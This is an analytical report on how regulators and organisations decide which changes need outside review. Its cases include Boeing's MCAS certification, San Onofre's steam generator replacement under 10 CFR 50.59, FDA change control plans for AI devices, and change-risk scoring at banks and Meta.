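The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alarms would affect pilots. On all three Lion Air and Ethiopian flights, a false reading set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, along with alerts that the left and right speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first, and none of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The board recommended that the FAA require aircraft makers to check their assumptions about pilots' responses against all the alarms a fault could cause. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman at the time, stressed in a statement that the recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions.

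The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which examined the certification process, found that nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete function, because its description and safety analysis were scattered across many documents. It believed that greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It also questioned whether meeting every regulation is enough to make a complex aircraft safe, since no set of rules can cover every interaction.

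The report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was much harsher. It accused Boeing of concealing information and the FAA of failing to oversee the company. Some of its strongest evidence came from the minutes of a 2013 meeting, at which Boeing employees worried that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA agreed. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS command in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not report this to the FAA or airlines.

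Boeing replied that it had not hidden MCAS, and had repeatedly identified it to regulators and customers by name and described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed the function, but objected to how the company had described it. In March 2016, the month it decided to expand MCAS, Boeing got the FAA's permission to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, said the manual was meant to give pilots only what they needed to fly the aircraft. That is a reasonable principle, but a pilot who has never heard of MCAS will find it harder to recognise what it is doing.

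In a 2021 settlement of a criminal charge, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, in 2022. Both Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the MAX met the regulations when the FAA certified it. The committee thought this made matters worse, because it meant that a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months. For other industries, that seems a more useful lesson than the deception. Honesty would have given the FAA a better chance of finding the danger, but someone would still have had to work out how one false reading would affect the whole aircraft and its crew.

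### Leveson's method applied to MCAS

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has developed a method for asking that kind of question. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she argues that accidents often result from interactions among components and the people who control them, even when every component does what its designers specified. MCAS is only a partial example, because a sensor gave false readings in both crashes. But the software responded to those readings as Boeing had specified.

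Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller receives. They then ask how each command could be dangerous: if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too short a time. For MCAS, one such analysis would go like this:

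1. The loss to prevent is the death of people aboard, and the hazard is a descent that the pilots can't stop.
2. MCAS controls the stabiliser, using one angle-of-attack reading. The pilots can override it, using what they see, hear and feel in the cockpit.
3. An unsafe control action is "MCAS commands the nose down when the real angle of attack is normal".
4. This could happen because the sensor reads too high and MCAS has nothing to compare it with. The pilots might not stop it because the same reading sets off other alarms, their manual doesn't mention MCAS, and the command returns after they correct it.
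5. The design therefore needs to compare sensors, limit repeated commands, and leave the pilots able to overpower MCAS.

Boeing had already identified the unsafe action in step 3, so merely listing dangerous commands would not have prevented the crashes. STPA might have helped at step 4, which examines how the false reading affects the pilots as well as the software. The requirements in step 5 closely resemble the changes the FAA demanded before the MAX could fly again. The FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor and MCAS's repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review.

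However, it is easy to produce a good analysis after the crashes. STPA gives no probabilities, so engineers can't use it to decide which of hundreds of possible causes deserve the most money. They also can't be sure they have found every cause. Many of the favourable comparisons with older methods come from people who teach or use STPA. It works best alongside calculations of failure rates, and it works only if engineers repeat it after a change. If they had done an STPA of the 0.6-degree version and not updated it when the design changed in March 2016, it would have been out of date, as Boeing's safety assessment was.

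### The 2020 law and what has happened since

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires aircraft makers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. It also restricts the FAA from delegating certification of critical new features until it has checked the assumptions about pilots, and allows fines for managers who interfere with employees acting for the FAA. Congress renewed some of the act's provisions in 2024.

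The results have been mixed. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated staff had made retaliation against them less likely, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoffs. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations the inspector general made in 2021 and said it would complete them by 2025, according to airfreight.news' *Watchdog calls FAA oversight still inadequate after reforms*. In August 2024 the FAA updated its main rule on system safety assessments, more than 20 years after an advisory group recommended doing so.

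The changed product rule has moved more slowly. More than five years after the law required the FAA to review it, the agency is still receiving advice on how to rewrite it. The FAA set up the advisory committee in 2024, and the committee made 14 recommendations that December. The FAA then asked for clearer definitions, including of a "substantial" change and an "affected area". The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), dated 8 July, provides these and proposes a repeated check that the list of affected areas is complete. That check would help in a case like MCAS only if engineers also asked which unchanged parts the new function relied on.

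The FAA's June proposal, *Transport Airplane and Propulsion Certification Modernization* (2026), would reduce the number of exemptions and special conditions needed to certify an airliner. The agency expects this to save time and money without making aircraft less safe. It might also give FAA engineers more time for unfamiliar designs, unless the agency uses the savings to reduce its own involvement in certification.

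The FAA has also returned some work to Boeing, which since 20 July 2026 has again been able to issue airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate, whereas a type certificate covers the design. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA had issued them in alternate weeks, and the FAA (2026) found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own. This is better evidence about delegation than most regulators have, though both sides knew about the comparison. It is weak evidence of whether Boeing's staff would challenge a design decision like the one to enlarge MCAS, because inspecting a finished aircraft against an approved design is a much more clearly defined task.

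### Why airliners are so safe

In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide rate of fatal airliner crashes at one for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over the previous five years. US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. That record ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington and killed 67 people, but flying remains very safe.

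Certification is one reason airliners are safe. It bans single failures that would be catastrophic, so designers have to provide backups, and an aircraft can usually survive a fault that nobody predicted. Manufacturers also have to write down their assumptions and evidence so that others can check them, although the MAX's records were too scattered for this to work well. Despite its faults, the changed product rule is one reason that designs change slowly and that most parts of a new model have already flown for millions of hours.

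Much of aviation's safety record also depends on what happens after certification. Airlines train crews and inspect aircraft on fixed schedules. Independent investigators study accidents and publish what they find, and the FAA can order every operator to make a repair or stop flying. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide within days of the second crash, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months, but they had missed the chance to ground it after the first crash.

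We can't tell from the accident rate how much each of these contributes. The low rate is strong evidence that the whole arrangement works, but weaker evidence that any particular change is safe, because one bad design can have little effect on an average over thousands of familiar aircraft. The Boeing 777 flew for 18 years before a passenger died in a crash. The MAX had two fatal crashes in its first half a million flights, about ten times the worldwide rate, even though it came from one of the most experienced makers and most of its design had been flying for years.

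## The San Onofre nuclear plant: deciding which changes need outside approval

Like the FAA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can't examine every change to the machines it regulates. It gives the operators of nuclear plants a written test for deciding which changes need its approval, and they can make the rest without it. In 2010 and 2011 the operator of San Onofre, a plant on the coast of southern California, used this test when it replaced four of the plant's largest components. The replacements had a serious design error. One leaked in January 2012, and the plant never produced power again.

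### The screen and the eight questions

Every US reactor has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents its designers considered, and the calculations showing that the plant would cope with them. The rule on changes, 10 CFR 50.59, uses this report as its baseline. Under the current text, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a modification counts as a change only if it affects what a part is designed to do, how the part does it, or an evaluation showing that the part will work, so repainting a pump doesn't count.

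The operator first screens each proposal to see whether it could have such an effect for the worse. If so, the operator's engineers answer eight questions in writing. Would the change:

1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent?
2. make safety equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction?
3. make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse?
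4. make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse?
5. make possible a type of accident that the report doesn't cover?
6. make possible a malfunction with a result that the report doesn't cover?
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material?
8. depart from a method of calculation in the report, either by adjusting it so that the results become less cautious or by switching to one that the NRC has not approved for that purpose?

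The operator must apply for a licence amendment if any answer is yes or if the change alters the operating limits written into its licence. NRC staff review the application, and members of the public can request a hearing. If neither condition applies, the operator may make the change without NRC approval, but it must keep a written explanation and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

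Suppose the safety report assumes that an emergency pump starts within ten seconds, and engineers want to install one that takes twelve. The slower start could affect safety, so the proposal goes on to the eight questions. The engineers then calculate whether the two extra seconds would make any accident in the report more than minimally worse. If not, and the other seven answers are also no, the plant can install the pump without outside approval.

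Few proposals reach a full evaluation. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee’s Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process To Replace* (2014) reports a yearly average of about 475 screenings and five full evaluations per reactor, or 49,000 across the country.

The word "minimal" leaves room for judgement. In 1999, NRC staff and the industry agreed on a numerical test for the consequences of an accident. An increase in the calculated radiation dose is minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. If the calculated dose is 5 units and the limit is 25, a change may add 2 units. The next change may add a tenth of the remaining gap, and ten such changes would raise the dose to 18 units, unless it reached a separate guideline value first. An advisory committee to the NRC thought the staff had not adequately justified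 the 10% figure.

### New steam generators

San Onofre had two working reactors, Units 2 and 3, with two steam generators each. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes shaped like an upside-down U. It boils a separate supply of water outside the tubes, and the steam drives the turbines. The tubes also keep the reactor's radioactive water in, so a broken tube can let radioactive material escape.

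The original tubes were wearing out, and in 2004 the operator, Southern California Edison, hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build replacement generators in a project that was to cost about $680 million. The new generators were as tall as the old ones, but their tubes were made of a different alloy, which resists corrosion better but conducts heat less well. They needed more tube surface to produce the same power, so Mitsubishi fitted 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, packed them more tightly and left out a central support column.

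Edison told the NRC in 2006 that it intended to replace the generators under 50.59. It did apply for two amendments, one on the criteria for inspecting and repairing tubes and the other on the peak pressure in the containment building after an accident. The NRC approved both in June 2009, but neither covered the replacement as a whole.

Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, later pointed out that Edison had asked bidders for a design that would need no amendment. The NRC did not dispute this. It defended the practice in its reply to the group's petition, *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, because its guidance allows an operator to redesign a change until it no longer needs approval. This is reasonable if the redesign makes the change safer, but it also gives the designers a reason to want to answer no to all eight questions before they have done the calculations.

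### How the tubes wore out

On 31 January 2012 operators detected a leak in Unit 3 and shut the reactor down. Its new generators had run for only 11 months. The leak exposed the public to at most about one two-millionth of the annual radiation limit. Inspectors found that more than 100 tubes had been rubbing against their neighbours, and eight failed a pressure test. In Unit 2, which had run for about twice as long, they found this kind of wear on only two tubes.

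The cause was a vibration called fluid-elastic instability. Steam and water rushing past a tube always make it move a little. Above a critical speed, the tube's own movement alters the flow in a way that pushes it further, and the vibration grows rapidly. Engineers estimate the critical speed with Connors' equation:

V = K f √(2πζm / ρ)

Here f is the tube's natural frequency of vibration, m is its mass per metre, ζ measures how quickly its vibrations die away, ρ is the density of the fluid, and K is a constant that engineers find by experiment. A tube held at fewer points has a lower natural frequency. Doubling the unsupported length of a straight tube cuts both f and the critical speed to about a quarter.

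The stability ratio is the actual speed divided by the critical speed, and it has to stay below 1. Mitsubishi's calculated ratios were no higher than 0.5, but they relied on speeds from a program called FIT-III. NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), the report of a special inspection team, shows that these speeds were far too low. For one tube that several analyses covered, FIT-III gave 2.5 metres a second. A different program gave 5.2 when the NRC ran it and 5.6 when Mitsubishi did. If the real speed is a little over twice the predicted one, a calculated ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a real ratio slightly above 1.

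Mitsubishi fed FIT-III's results into a second program, which calculated the vibration. The inspectors found nothing wrong with how Mitsubishi had validated the second program, but that validation could not correct for wrong inputs. Mitsubishi had also multiplied FIT-III's speeds by 1.5 and counted this as a safety margin, but the inspectors found that the multiplier was needed just to make the results match test data. Mitsubishi had not tested a physical model of this design.

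The second mistake was common to the whole industry. The curved top of each tube can vibrate sideways, towards the flat bars that separate it from the next row, or within its own plane, along the bars. Designers guarded against sideways vibration and assumed that this would also prevent vibration along the bars. At San Onofre the bars did not press on the tubes hard enough to stop them sliding. No steam generator was known to have failed this way before. The looser fit in Unit 3 probably explains why its tubes wore so much faster, since the flow was practically the same in both units.

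### Who was responsible

People on both sides had doubted FIT-III. According to the NRC (2013), Edison's staff repeatedly questioned its results during the design work but then accepted them. Mitsubishi hired outside consultants but did not rigorously evaluate all their comments on the program.

T&D World's *SCE* (2013) reports that the NRC issued a notice to Mitsubishi for its flawed computer modelling and cited Edison for failing to make sure that the modelling was adequate. NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2013) made the finding against Edison final that December. The NRC rated the finding "white", meaning it had low to moderate safety significance.

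Edison accepted that it was responsible for oversight but blamed the maker. Edison vice president Pete Dietrich said in the Los Angeles Times' *Federal regulator issues San Onofre proposed citations* that Mitsubishi was "accountable for its failure to provide properly functioning steam generators". Mitsubishi's own investigation acknowledged that its models had miscalculated the flow, and identified the root cause as a lack of internal requirements for ensuring that the bars would hold the tubes against this kind of movement. Edison has a point about who made the error, but its position is weaker because its own engineers had seen reasons to distrust the program.

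Edison hoped to restart Unit 2 at 70% power. In June 2013, while the NRC was still reviewing the plan, Edison abandoned it and closed both reactors permanently.

### Why the eight questions did not help

Edison's engineers screened the Unit 2 steam generator replacement and sent three matters on for full evaluation, all of them changes in methods of calculation. Because they had sent on no physical changes, they marked the first seven questions, which were about physical effects, "N/A". They answered no to the eighth.

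To answer the first question properly, the engineers would have had to say whether the new generators made a burst steam generator tube more likely, because that is one of the accidents a safety report covers. When NRC analysts roughly estimated the risk in 2012, they assumed that the worn tubes had at least doubled the frequency of a burst, which is plainly more than a minimal increase. But in 2009 the engineers would have relied on Mitsubishi's vibration analysis, which predicted no problem, so they would have answered no.

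Any rule that sorts changes by risk has this circularity. Outside review is meant to find dangers that the people making a change have missed. If those people use their own understanding of the system to decide what to send for review, they will send only the changes they already know to be dangerous. If Edison had known the true speed of the steam, it would have answered yes, or more likely gone back to Mitsubishi for a different design, and the NRC's review would hardly have mattered.

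*Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) gives the NRC staff's defence of the rule. The staff argued that separate quality rules require someone other than the original designer to check first that a design works. The eight questions in 50.59 were only ever meant to determine whether a change already known to be safe also needs an amendment. On their view, 50.59 worked as intended and the design check failed.

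That describes the rule correctly, but it means the eight questions are a much weaker safeguard than they appear. Dapas and colleagues seem to make conflicting claims about this. They write that the rule "does not constitute the final determination of safety", and ten pages later that a change meeting its criteria demonstrates continued adequate protection of the public. The second claim holds only if the questions were answered correctly.

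### What the NRC's inspectors saw

Every three years, NRC inspectors visit each plant and examine a sample of the changes that the operator has approved for itself. In 2009, three inspectors spent about two weeks at San Onofre. The steam generators were among the 35 items they examined, but the inspectors found nothing wrong.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General called this a missed opportunity. The inspector who reviewed the generators had joined the NRC straight from college, was on roughly his second inspection of this kind, and recalled spending two or three days on the file. Edison's screening had left out at least 14 changes in methods of calculation. Two NRC specialists who later read the same file found conclusions in it that had no supporting evidence. The inspector general found "no assurance" that the inspectors had been right to accept Edison's decision.

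NRC officials could not agree afterwards on whether Edison had needed an amendment. The special inspection team found Edison's decision not to apply consistent with the rule, apart from a minor violation in the paperwork. The acting head of reactor regulation said he couldn't tell, because of gaps in the records. A former deputy head of the regional office thought, in hindsight, that Edison should have applied. If specialists with years to study one change can't say whether it needed approval, operators can't be deciding this very consistently for thousands of changes.

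Better paperwork would not have revealed the faulty flow speeds, though. The inspectors were checking whether Edison had applied the rule correctly, and they relied on Edison's account of the design to do so.

A full review might have done better. The former head of the regional office said that the generators were "basically unlicensable" and that a reviewer would have noticed that Mitsubishi's design allowed steam to fill up to 95% of the space around some tubes, when no other plant went above 90%. This is a good argument because a reviewer could have spotted the outlier without knowing that FIT-III was wrong. But he was speaking after the failure. Dapas and colleagues admit that the NRC's guidance for reviewers was vague about vibration in steam generators, and a reviewer who shared the industry's assumption about how tubes move might have accepted Mitsubishi's explanation.

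The former head of reactor regulation defended the existing system, saying that the NRC's job is to protect the public, not to make sure that companies buy good equipment. Of the 65 plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced them under 50.59, and he knew of no comparable problem at the others. The leak was tiny, and the operators shut the reactor down as they should. These points are true, and they would be a strong case for leaving the rule alone if radiation were the only concern. But the plant closed nine years before its licences ran out, and its owners and customers might not want the rule left alone.

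### Sorting by novelty instead of risk

Operators can partly avoid the circularity by sorting changes by features they can see without knowing how dangerous a change is, such as novelty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators make 10,000 changes, 100 of them dangerous, and send 500 for outside review, including 90 of the dangerous ones. Even perfect reviewers would miss the ten dangerous changes among the 9,500 they were never sent. Checking a random 5% of those 9,500 would find at least one of the ten only about 40% of the time. But if 200 of the 9,500 were unlike anything tried before, including five of the ten dangerous ones, reviewing those 200 would find half of the dangerous changes that had been missed.

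After San Onofre, NRC staff proposed that reviewers first ask whether a steam generator's design resembled ones that had already worked, and examine the calculations in detail only if it did not. Limited data suggested that conditions inside San Onofre's generators were outside the range in which earlier generators had worked. A statistical model trained on past failures might not have helped, because no generator had failed the way San Onofre's did.

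The NRC is moving towards using calculated risk for some newer plants. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* describes guidance for plants whose licences rest more heavily on estimated accident probabilities and to which the 50.59 criteria "may not readily apply". Using probabilities should make decisions about which changes need approval more consistent than a word like "minimal" does, but it also makes those decisions depend even more on the operator's model of the plant.

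European railways use a broader set of criteria. Under an EU regulation of 2013, a company that wants to change a railway first decides whether the change affects safety. If it does, the company uses expert judgement and six criteria to decide whether the change is "significant". A significant change needs a formal risk assessment, which an independent body examines. Here is how the six criteria might have applied to San Onofre.

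| Criterion | Question | San Onofre's steam generators |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | How bad is the worst credible failure? | A burst tube could release radioactive steam |
| Novelty | Is it new to the industry or to this company? | New alloy, tighter packing, no central column |
| Complexity | How complicated is the change? | Nearly 10,000 tubes in each generator |
| Monitoring | Can people watch it in use and step in? | They could detect leaks, but could inspect tubes only during shutdowns |
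| Reversibility | Can the company go back? | Hardly, since each generator weighed over 600 tons |
| Accumulation | What do recent minor changes add up to? | An NRC official said 25 years of changes were missing from the safety report |

Most of these answers don't depend on the steam's speed, so an engineer who trusted FIT-III completely could still have seen that the change was worth a second opinion. The criterion on accumulation also addresses a weakness of the American test for "minimal" doses, under which ten small increases can each pass separately.

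The railway rule is still partly circular. The company proposing the change makes the decision, and if it concludes at the first step that safety is unaffected, it never applies the six criteria. The regulation also gives no scores or thresholds, so two companies could reasonably treat the same change differently. Sending more changes for outside review also creates more work for the reviewers. If American nuclear plants sent even 5% of their screened changes to an independent body, it would receive more than 2,000 a year.

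### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, normally requires a new application before a maker changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. That works for an artificial hip, but the maker of an AI program that reads scans may want to retrain it several times a year. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The maker can then release any update the plan covers without a new application.

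The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it reissued in August 2025, sets out three parts of a plan:

- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and pass marks, and how the update will reach users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and of how the protocol controls those risks

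Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow the maker to retrain it for new models of scanner, provided that each new version finds at least 95% of the strokes in a set of scans it has never seen and raises no more false alarms than the old one. The maker could not release a version that failed either test. Using the program to look for tumours would be a new purpose and need a new application for approval.

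The FDA's public list of AI devices passed 1,200 in 2025, but only a small minority of them had such a plan. Makers may find it hard to say in advance exactly what they will want to change.

As with Cloudflare's staged releases, the maker sets the pass marks in advance, but here an outsider examines them too. Edison and the NRC had no such agreement about what would count as adequate evidence for a steam generator. But a fixed test can become less reliable as the maker reuses it. If each unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the maker tries 20 of them on the same scans, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, assuming the results are independent. So the plan also has to limit how often the maker can reuse its test data.

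The company must still decide whether each update falls within the plan, and it can make the same kind of mistake as Edison. For example, one of the new scanners might be used mostly in children's hospitals. The plan permits retraining for new scanners, and the program passes its test, which includes only adults. The engineers think they have only added a scanner, so they see no reason to ask the FDA about children.

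## Change approval at a bank, and models that predict which changes will fail

At banks, as at nuclear plants, the people proposing a change help decide how much scrutiny it gets. A large bank handles far more changes than a plant, often hundreds of thousands a year, so it needs a quick way to sort them. Many banks have the requester fill in a questionnaire, and some are now trying models that learn from past incidents.

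### From request to board

An engineer who wants to change a bank's systems opens a change request, which describes the change and the plans for making it, testing it and reversing it if it fails. The engineer also answers questions about how much the change could affect, how complete the testing is, whether a rollback is ready, and whether any regulations apply. Software scores the answers and rates the change as low, medium or high risk.

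The bank's £10,000 payment limit might score 3 points for affecting every customer, 2 for incomplete testing and 1 for touching a regulated service (these points are invented for illustration). If medium risk starts at 6, the change is medium risk. If an engineer then decides that the testing is complete after all, the total falls to 4 and the change becomes low risk.

The request then goes to approvers. Routine "standard" changes usually have advance approval, emergency changes follow a faster route, and major changes normally go to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists that assesses, authorises and schedules them. At the Royal Bank of Canada, about four people approve each request and a review takes ten minutes on average, according to Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues (2026), in *SENTRY*. In that time, an approver may have to search several separate systems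 to find out what depends on the changed program and whether it has failed recently, but what they learn rarely affects the risk rating.

Arulpragasam and colleagues consider the questionnaire subjective and easy to game. It rated only about 20% of the changes that later caused major incidents as medium or high risk. Gaming may not be the main reason it missed the rest. A requester who doesn't know that another program depends on the one being changed can answer every question honestly and still get the risk wrong, as Edison's engineers did at San Onofre.

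### How much the boards achieve

*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, covers more than a million changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. About 1.6% of all changes led to an incident, compared with 3.8% of major ones. Change advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none that year. The FCA suggested that many boards do more to schedule changes than to check whether they are safe.

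The approval rate is weak evidence of how useful the boards were, because about 96% of major changes caused no incident and even a perfect board would have approved those. A board can also improve a change without rejecting it, for example by asking for another test, and engineers may prepare more carefully when they know someone will question them. The 3.8% failure rate is for changes the boards had already reviewed, and nobody knows what it would have been without the boards.

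### DORA's surveys on outside approval

The best-known evidence on that question comes from DORA, a research programme that Google has run since 2018. DORA surveys people who build software about how their teams work and how their releases turn out. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim analysed more than 23,000 responses, collected from 2014 to 2017 according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board delivered changes more slowly and took longer to restore service after a failure, and their change failure rates were no lower. Forsgren and colleagues concluded that outside approval was worse than having no approval process.

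DORA's *Streamlining change approval* repeats the finding and recommends review by a colleague on the same team instead. Peer review can also satisfy regulations that forbid people from approving their own changes.

The finding about speed is easy to believe, since waiting for a board takes time. The finding about failures is weaker, because people reported their own teams' failure rates and the results from those years appear in broad bands, the lowest being 0–15%. The FCA's figures of 1.6% and 3.8% would both fall into that band, so a board could halve a bank's failures without the results showing it.

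A missing correlation can also hide a real benefit. Suppose that at a bank with old systems, 6% of changes would fail without a board and 4% fail with one. At a newer company with no board, 4% also fail. A survey of the two would find no difference in failure rates, although the board prevents a third of the bank's failures. This is a realistic worry because organisations with fragile systems seem more likely to set up boards. Statistical controls help only if the survey measured whatever makes the systems fragile.

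The FCA used firms' own records, which should be more accurate than recollection, but its main sample was only 23 firms. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents. So did firms that made smaller, more frequent releases, which fits DORA's advice. Firms that did more of their work using DevOps, the approach that DORA's research supports, had slightly higher failure rates, though the FCA thought the sample was too small to support a definite conclusion. On balance, a bank has good reason to stop sending ordinary changes to a board, though people outside a team can probably still find some of its mistakes.

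### AI, speed and stability

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on nearly 5,000 responses from June and July 2025. It measures release instability by the share of deployments that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to incidents. In 2024 DORA had linked greater use of AI to slower delivery and less stable releases. By 2025 heavier users of AI reported faster delivery but still more instability.

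DORA's result, as quoted by RedMonk (2025), compares what two people with the same traits, environment and processes "will report" if one of them uses AI more. DORA gives the effects in standardised units, so readers can't convert them into a number of extra failed changes.

Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he was not surprised, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second. Google Cloud argues that a larger volume of changes causes instability where testing and feedback are weak. That is plausible, but teams already in a hurry may be the ones that use AI most, and a survey taken at one time can't easily separate the two explanations.

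*DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that DORA is not running its survey this year, so there will be no 2026 edition to compare, while *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026) describes a decision to end the survey. DORA did publish a report in May on the financial return from AI. According to the summary in *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026), productivity dips for one to three months after an organisation adopts AI and then rises, and organisations with weak reviews and unclear workflows become more chaotic.

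The *State of AI impact in engineering Q2 report* from DX, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, adds that engineers have become less confident in their changes and that many organisations' change failure rates now swing by three percentage points, against an industry benchmark of 4%. This doesn't confirm DORA's result, because failure rates can swing more without rising on average.

### How SENTRY scores a change

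The Royal Bank of Canada's SENTRY system estimates a change's risk without relying on the requester's own assessment. It uses 28 inputs, including how important the application is, how many other systems depend on it, its recent incidents, and the type of change. One input measures how closely the request resembles past changes that caused trouble, and SENTRY calculates it in four steps:

1. It combines the request's descriptions with its implementation, test and backout plans.
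2. It ranks earlier requests by similarity of meaning, so that "database schema migration" matches "table restructuring", and separately by shared words, such as the name of an application.
3. It gives each earlier request a score of 0.4/(60 + rank by meaning) + 0.6/(60 + rank by words), and keeps the 100 highest.
4. It multiplies each score by points for the severity of any incident that followed, and adds up the results. A past change that caused no incident adds nothing.

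A past change ranked first in both rankings scores 1/61, or 0.0164, and one ranked hundredth in both scores 1/160, or 0.0063. The closest match so counts for less than three times as much as the hundredth, and the total depends mostly on how many of the 100 changes caused incidents and how serious those incidents were.

All 28 inputs go into a model made of many small decision trees. Each tree checks a few conditions, such as whether the application is one of the bank's most important and whether many systems depend on it. Training adds trees that correct the errors of earlier ones. The model outputs a probability, which the bank converts into low, medium or high risk. Approvers can also see how much each input raised or lowered the probability. Arulpragasam and colleagues decided not to use a large language model for the score, because the same request might get a different score an hour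 later and an auditor could not accept that.

The dataset contained about 183 changes that caused major incidents between January 2021 and June 2026, plus roughly four harmless or nearly harmless changes for each of them. The test set had 203 changes, 35 of which had caused major incidents. SENTRY flagged 22 of those 35, or 63%, which is about three times the share that the questionnaire flagged. It also flagged 18 of the 168 harmless or nearly harmless changes.

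This looks like an improvement on the questionnaire, but the evidence is weak because the test included only 35 bad changes. The true share could be from about 46% to 77%. The overall accuracy of 85% is hardly better than the 83% that a model would get by rating every change low risk. Another concern is that the bank calculated the inputs for old changes by querying live data. SENTRY leaves later requests out of its similarity search, but Arulpragasam and colleagues describe no such precaution for the count of recent incidents. If that count included incidents caused by the change being rated, the test would be too easy.

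### Meta's risk score

Meta began scoring changes as an alternative to code freezes, which are periods such as Black Friday when a company stops most releases. It first left decisions to its release engineers, then had experts list risky parts of the code, and later used a statistical model with about a dozen inputs, including the number of files changed, whether a file had been involved in an earlier incident, and the author's experience.

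In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) compared this model with language models that read a change's title, test plan and code. They trained the models on changes up to May 2023 and tested them on 181,052 later ones, of which 305 had caused serious incidents. Testing on later changes is closer to real use than testing on a random sample. Meta's experts had traced each incident to its cause, whereas most researchers have to guess which change was responsible.

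| Riskiest changes held back | Incident-causing changes caught: statistical model | Incident-causing changes caught: best language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Holding back 5%, 10% or 50% of changes at random would, on average, catch the same percentage of incident-causing changes. The language models beat the statistical model only after extra training on changes labelled by whether they had caused an incident. The best one had also been trained on Meta's past code changes, and it outperformed a model more than twice its size that had been trained only on code and text. It did almost as well in another part of the company, catching 39.4% of incident-causing changes when 10% of all changes were held back.

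"Caught" here means that the model would have held the change back, which prevents a failure only if someone then finds the fault. During a weekend freeze, a developer can wait until Monday and release the same code. The failure then still happens, though more engineers are at work to deal with it.

Other companies use scores in a similar way. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed technology company that has moved from freezes to risk scoring. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a model for Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, that is meant to reduce the need for freezes during live events. The model uses only the code change itself and flags risky changes for people to review, without blocking them.

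### What a flag or a pass means

Suppose a company makes 100,000 changes, and 500 of them cause incidents. A model flags 5,000 changes and catches 300 of the 500, which is much better than Meta's best result with 5% of changes held back. But 4,700 of the flags (94%) are false alarms, and the other 200 bad changes are among the 95,000 that pass.

The table compares this example with Meta's best model and with SENTRY. Arulpragasam and colleagues don't say how many changes the bank makes each year, so the last column assumes 100,000. It also assumes that the model would perform as it did in the test.

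| | Example | Meta, holding back 10% | SENTRY, in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100,000 | 181,052 | 100,000 |
| Changes that cause incidents | 500 | 305 | 33 |
| Changes flagged | 5,000 | 18,105 | about 10,700 |
| Bad changes caught | 300 | 129 | 21 |
| Flags that are false alarms | 94% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Bad changes that pass | 200 | 176 | 12 |

In SENTRY's test, 55% of the flags were correct, because 17% of the test changes had caused major incidents. Such changes are so rare in practice that only about one flag in 500 would be correct. The real figure may be somewhat better, since the test probably contained a larger share of changes that had caused minor incidents than a bank would normally see, and those should be harder to tell from changes that cause major ones.

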